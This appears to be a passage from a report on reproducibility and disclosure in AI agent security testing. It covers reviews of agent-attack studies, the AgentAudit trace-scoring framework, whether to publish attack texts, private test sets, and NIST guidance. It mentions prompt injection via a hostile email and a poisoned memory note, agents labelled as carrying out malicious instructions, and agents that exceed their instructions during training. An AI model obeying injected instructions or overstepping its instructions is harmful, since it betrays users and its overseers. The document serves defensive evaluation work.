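Baek and colleagues' review shows that published work is far from a complete record. They examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released at least some material, together with 11 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks and 16 of the studies test single agents. Only seven studies tested a defence. Failures of human oversight and attacks that persist across sessions also received less attention.

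These counts cover only studies that released something, so the review doesn't show how common public code is in the field. Ten of the benchmarks also come from this group of studies, so the two sets of counts aren't independent evidence.

Baek and colleagues list released code for 20 of the 22 studies, but evaluation scripts, configurations or harnesses for only eight, which suggests that even this group would be hard to repeat in full. Eight may be too low, since it excludes AgentDojo, whose benchmark code checks for success. Baek and colleagues did not rerun any of the studies for this count, and they warn that published files may be incomplete or depend on models and services that have since changed.

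The review also describes two studies whose results only appear to conflict, because the attackers had different powers and the studies measured different harms. In one, agents that passed messages along a chain were especially vulnerable to someone altering those messages. In the other, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private data. Without a record of the attacker's position, a reader might mistake the second study for a failed replication of the first.

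### Scoring an agent from its traces

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that separates running an agent from judging it. One part records a trace of the run, including the prompt the model received, its plan where available, tool calls and results, and changes to the environment. Another part gives the finished trace ten scores, covering areas such as planning, memory, choice of tools and security. Because the scoring uses only the trace, a later team can apply new criteria without running the agent again, which is useful when the original model no longer exists.

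The method needs the full trace. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that some proprietary systems expose too little of it for the checks on planning, memory and tool calls to run. An outsider testing a commercial mail assistant might see the request, the reply and the sent message, but not the note in memory that caused the problem. The vendor could provide the missing parts, but the outsider would have to trust that they were complete.

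In the published test, five models each attempted nine tasks once. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with an average of 95.1 out of 100, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every trace. The researchers point out that with one attempt per task, a single unusual run could noticeably change a model's average.

Some of the labels also look wrong. On the task with a hostile email, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 but was labeled "Unsafe_Compliance", the label for understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task and was labeled "Safe_by_incompetence". Both models also received the unsafe label on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. A second team couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the agent or the judge had made the mistake. It would need the traces, which people or another judge could review.

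### Publishing attacks and withholding tests

Another team needs the attack texts to rerun a test, but attackers can use them too. The risk extends beyond the tested product, because attacks that worked on one strong model in the Gray Swan competition often worked on others. But if the original team withholds everything, readers can't check whether an attack was realistic or whether the success check counted the right event.

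Whether to publish the text of an attack should depend on whether a fix exists. Once a vendor has fixed the flaw an attack used, publishing the text does little further harm to users who have updated. No such fix exists for a model's general tendency to follow injected instructions. For attacks that exploit this tendency, a team could publish its search method, budget and success checks, and share working texts only with researchers who agree to protect them. Teams without the texts could then write new attacks under the same conditions, but they couldn't rerun the original test exactly. Whoever controls access to the texts can also exclude critics.

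Publishing test cases creates a related problem, because developers can train models on them. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST has begun to do this in its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The program will initially test models that process images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*), so it doesn't yet offer a private test for agents.

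Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argue that keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize or build on. AgentDojo supports their point, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues could correct its errors only because its code was public. Private test cases also become less private with use, because every test of a hosted model sends them to its provider, which may store them.

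A team can use the same method to write two sets of test cases, one public and one private. Outsiders can then check the public cases for errors, and a much better score on those than on the private cases suggests that the developer has trained on them. The team can also publish a hash of the private cases before testing and release the cases when it retires them. A matching hash would prove that nobody changed the cases after seeing the results, though it wouldn't show that they were good tests.

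### Official guidance as of December 2026

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, describes work on industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on identity and authorization until 2 April, planned listening sessions from April, and promised guidelines "in the months ahead". The project page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), adds that NIST develops security evaluations that consumers could use to compare products.

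Much of NIST's guidance relevant to such evaluations is still in draft:

- AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems, from the choice of benchmark to the report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March, and the International Network's document from July still links to the draft.
- AI 200-2 proposes an evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon. NIST accepted comments on it from 7 August to 6 October.
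- A new edition of the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning concentrates on agents and includes an index of attacks on them. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November and will take comments until 18 December. Assessors could use the index to give the same attack the same name, which STRIDE often fails to achieve.
- A draft announced on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks. This is a different question from whether a stranger can take control of an agent.

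("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that recent NIST documents use where earlier ones had "AI".)

None of these is a finished standard for assessing an agent's security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a joint NIST, NSA and CISA document from October 2026, includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten voluntary practices. But it deals with agents that exceed their instructions during training or evaluation, and its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. A prompt injection against the mail assistant would therefore not count as an incident, although the advice to keep evidence applies equally well.

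The International Network's document covers less than its title suggests. It leaves out red teaming and agent testing, and refers readers who test agents to AI 800-2 and several research papers. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and both internal and external validity. That requirement applies to models, so a company could meet it without recording the permissions or memory of any product built on them.
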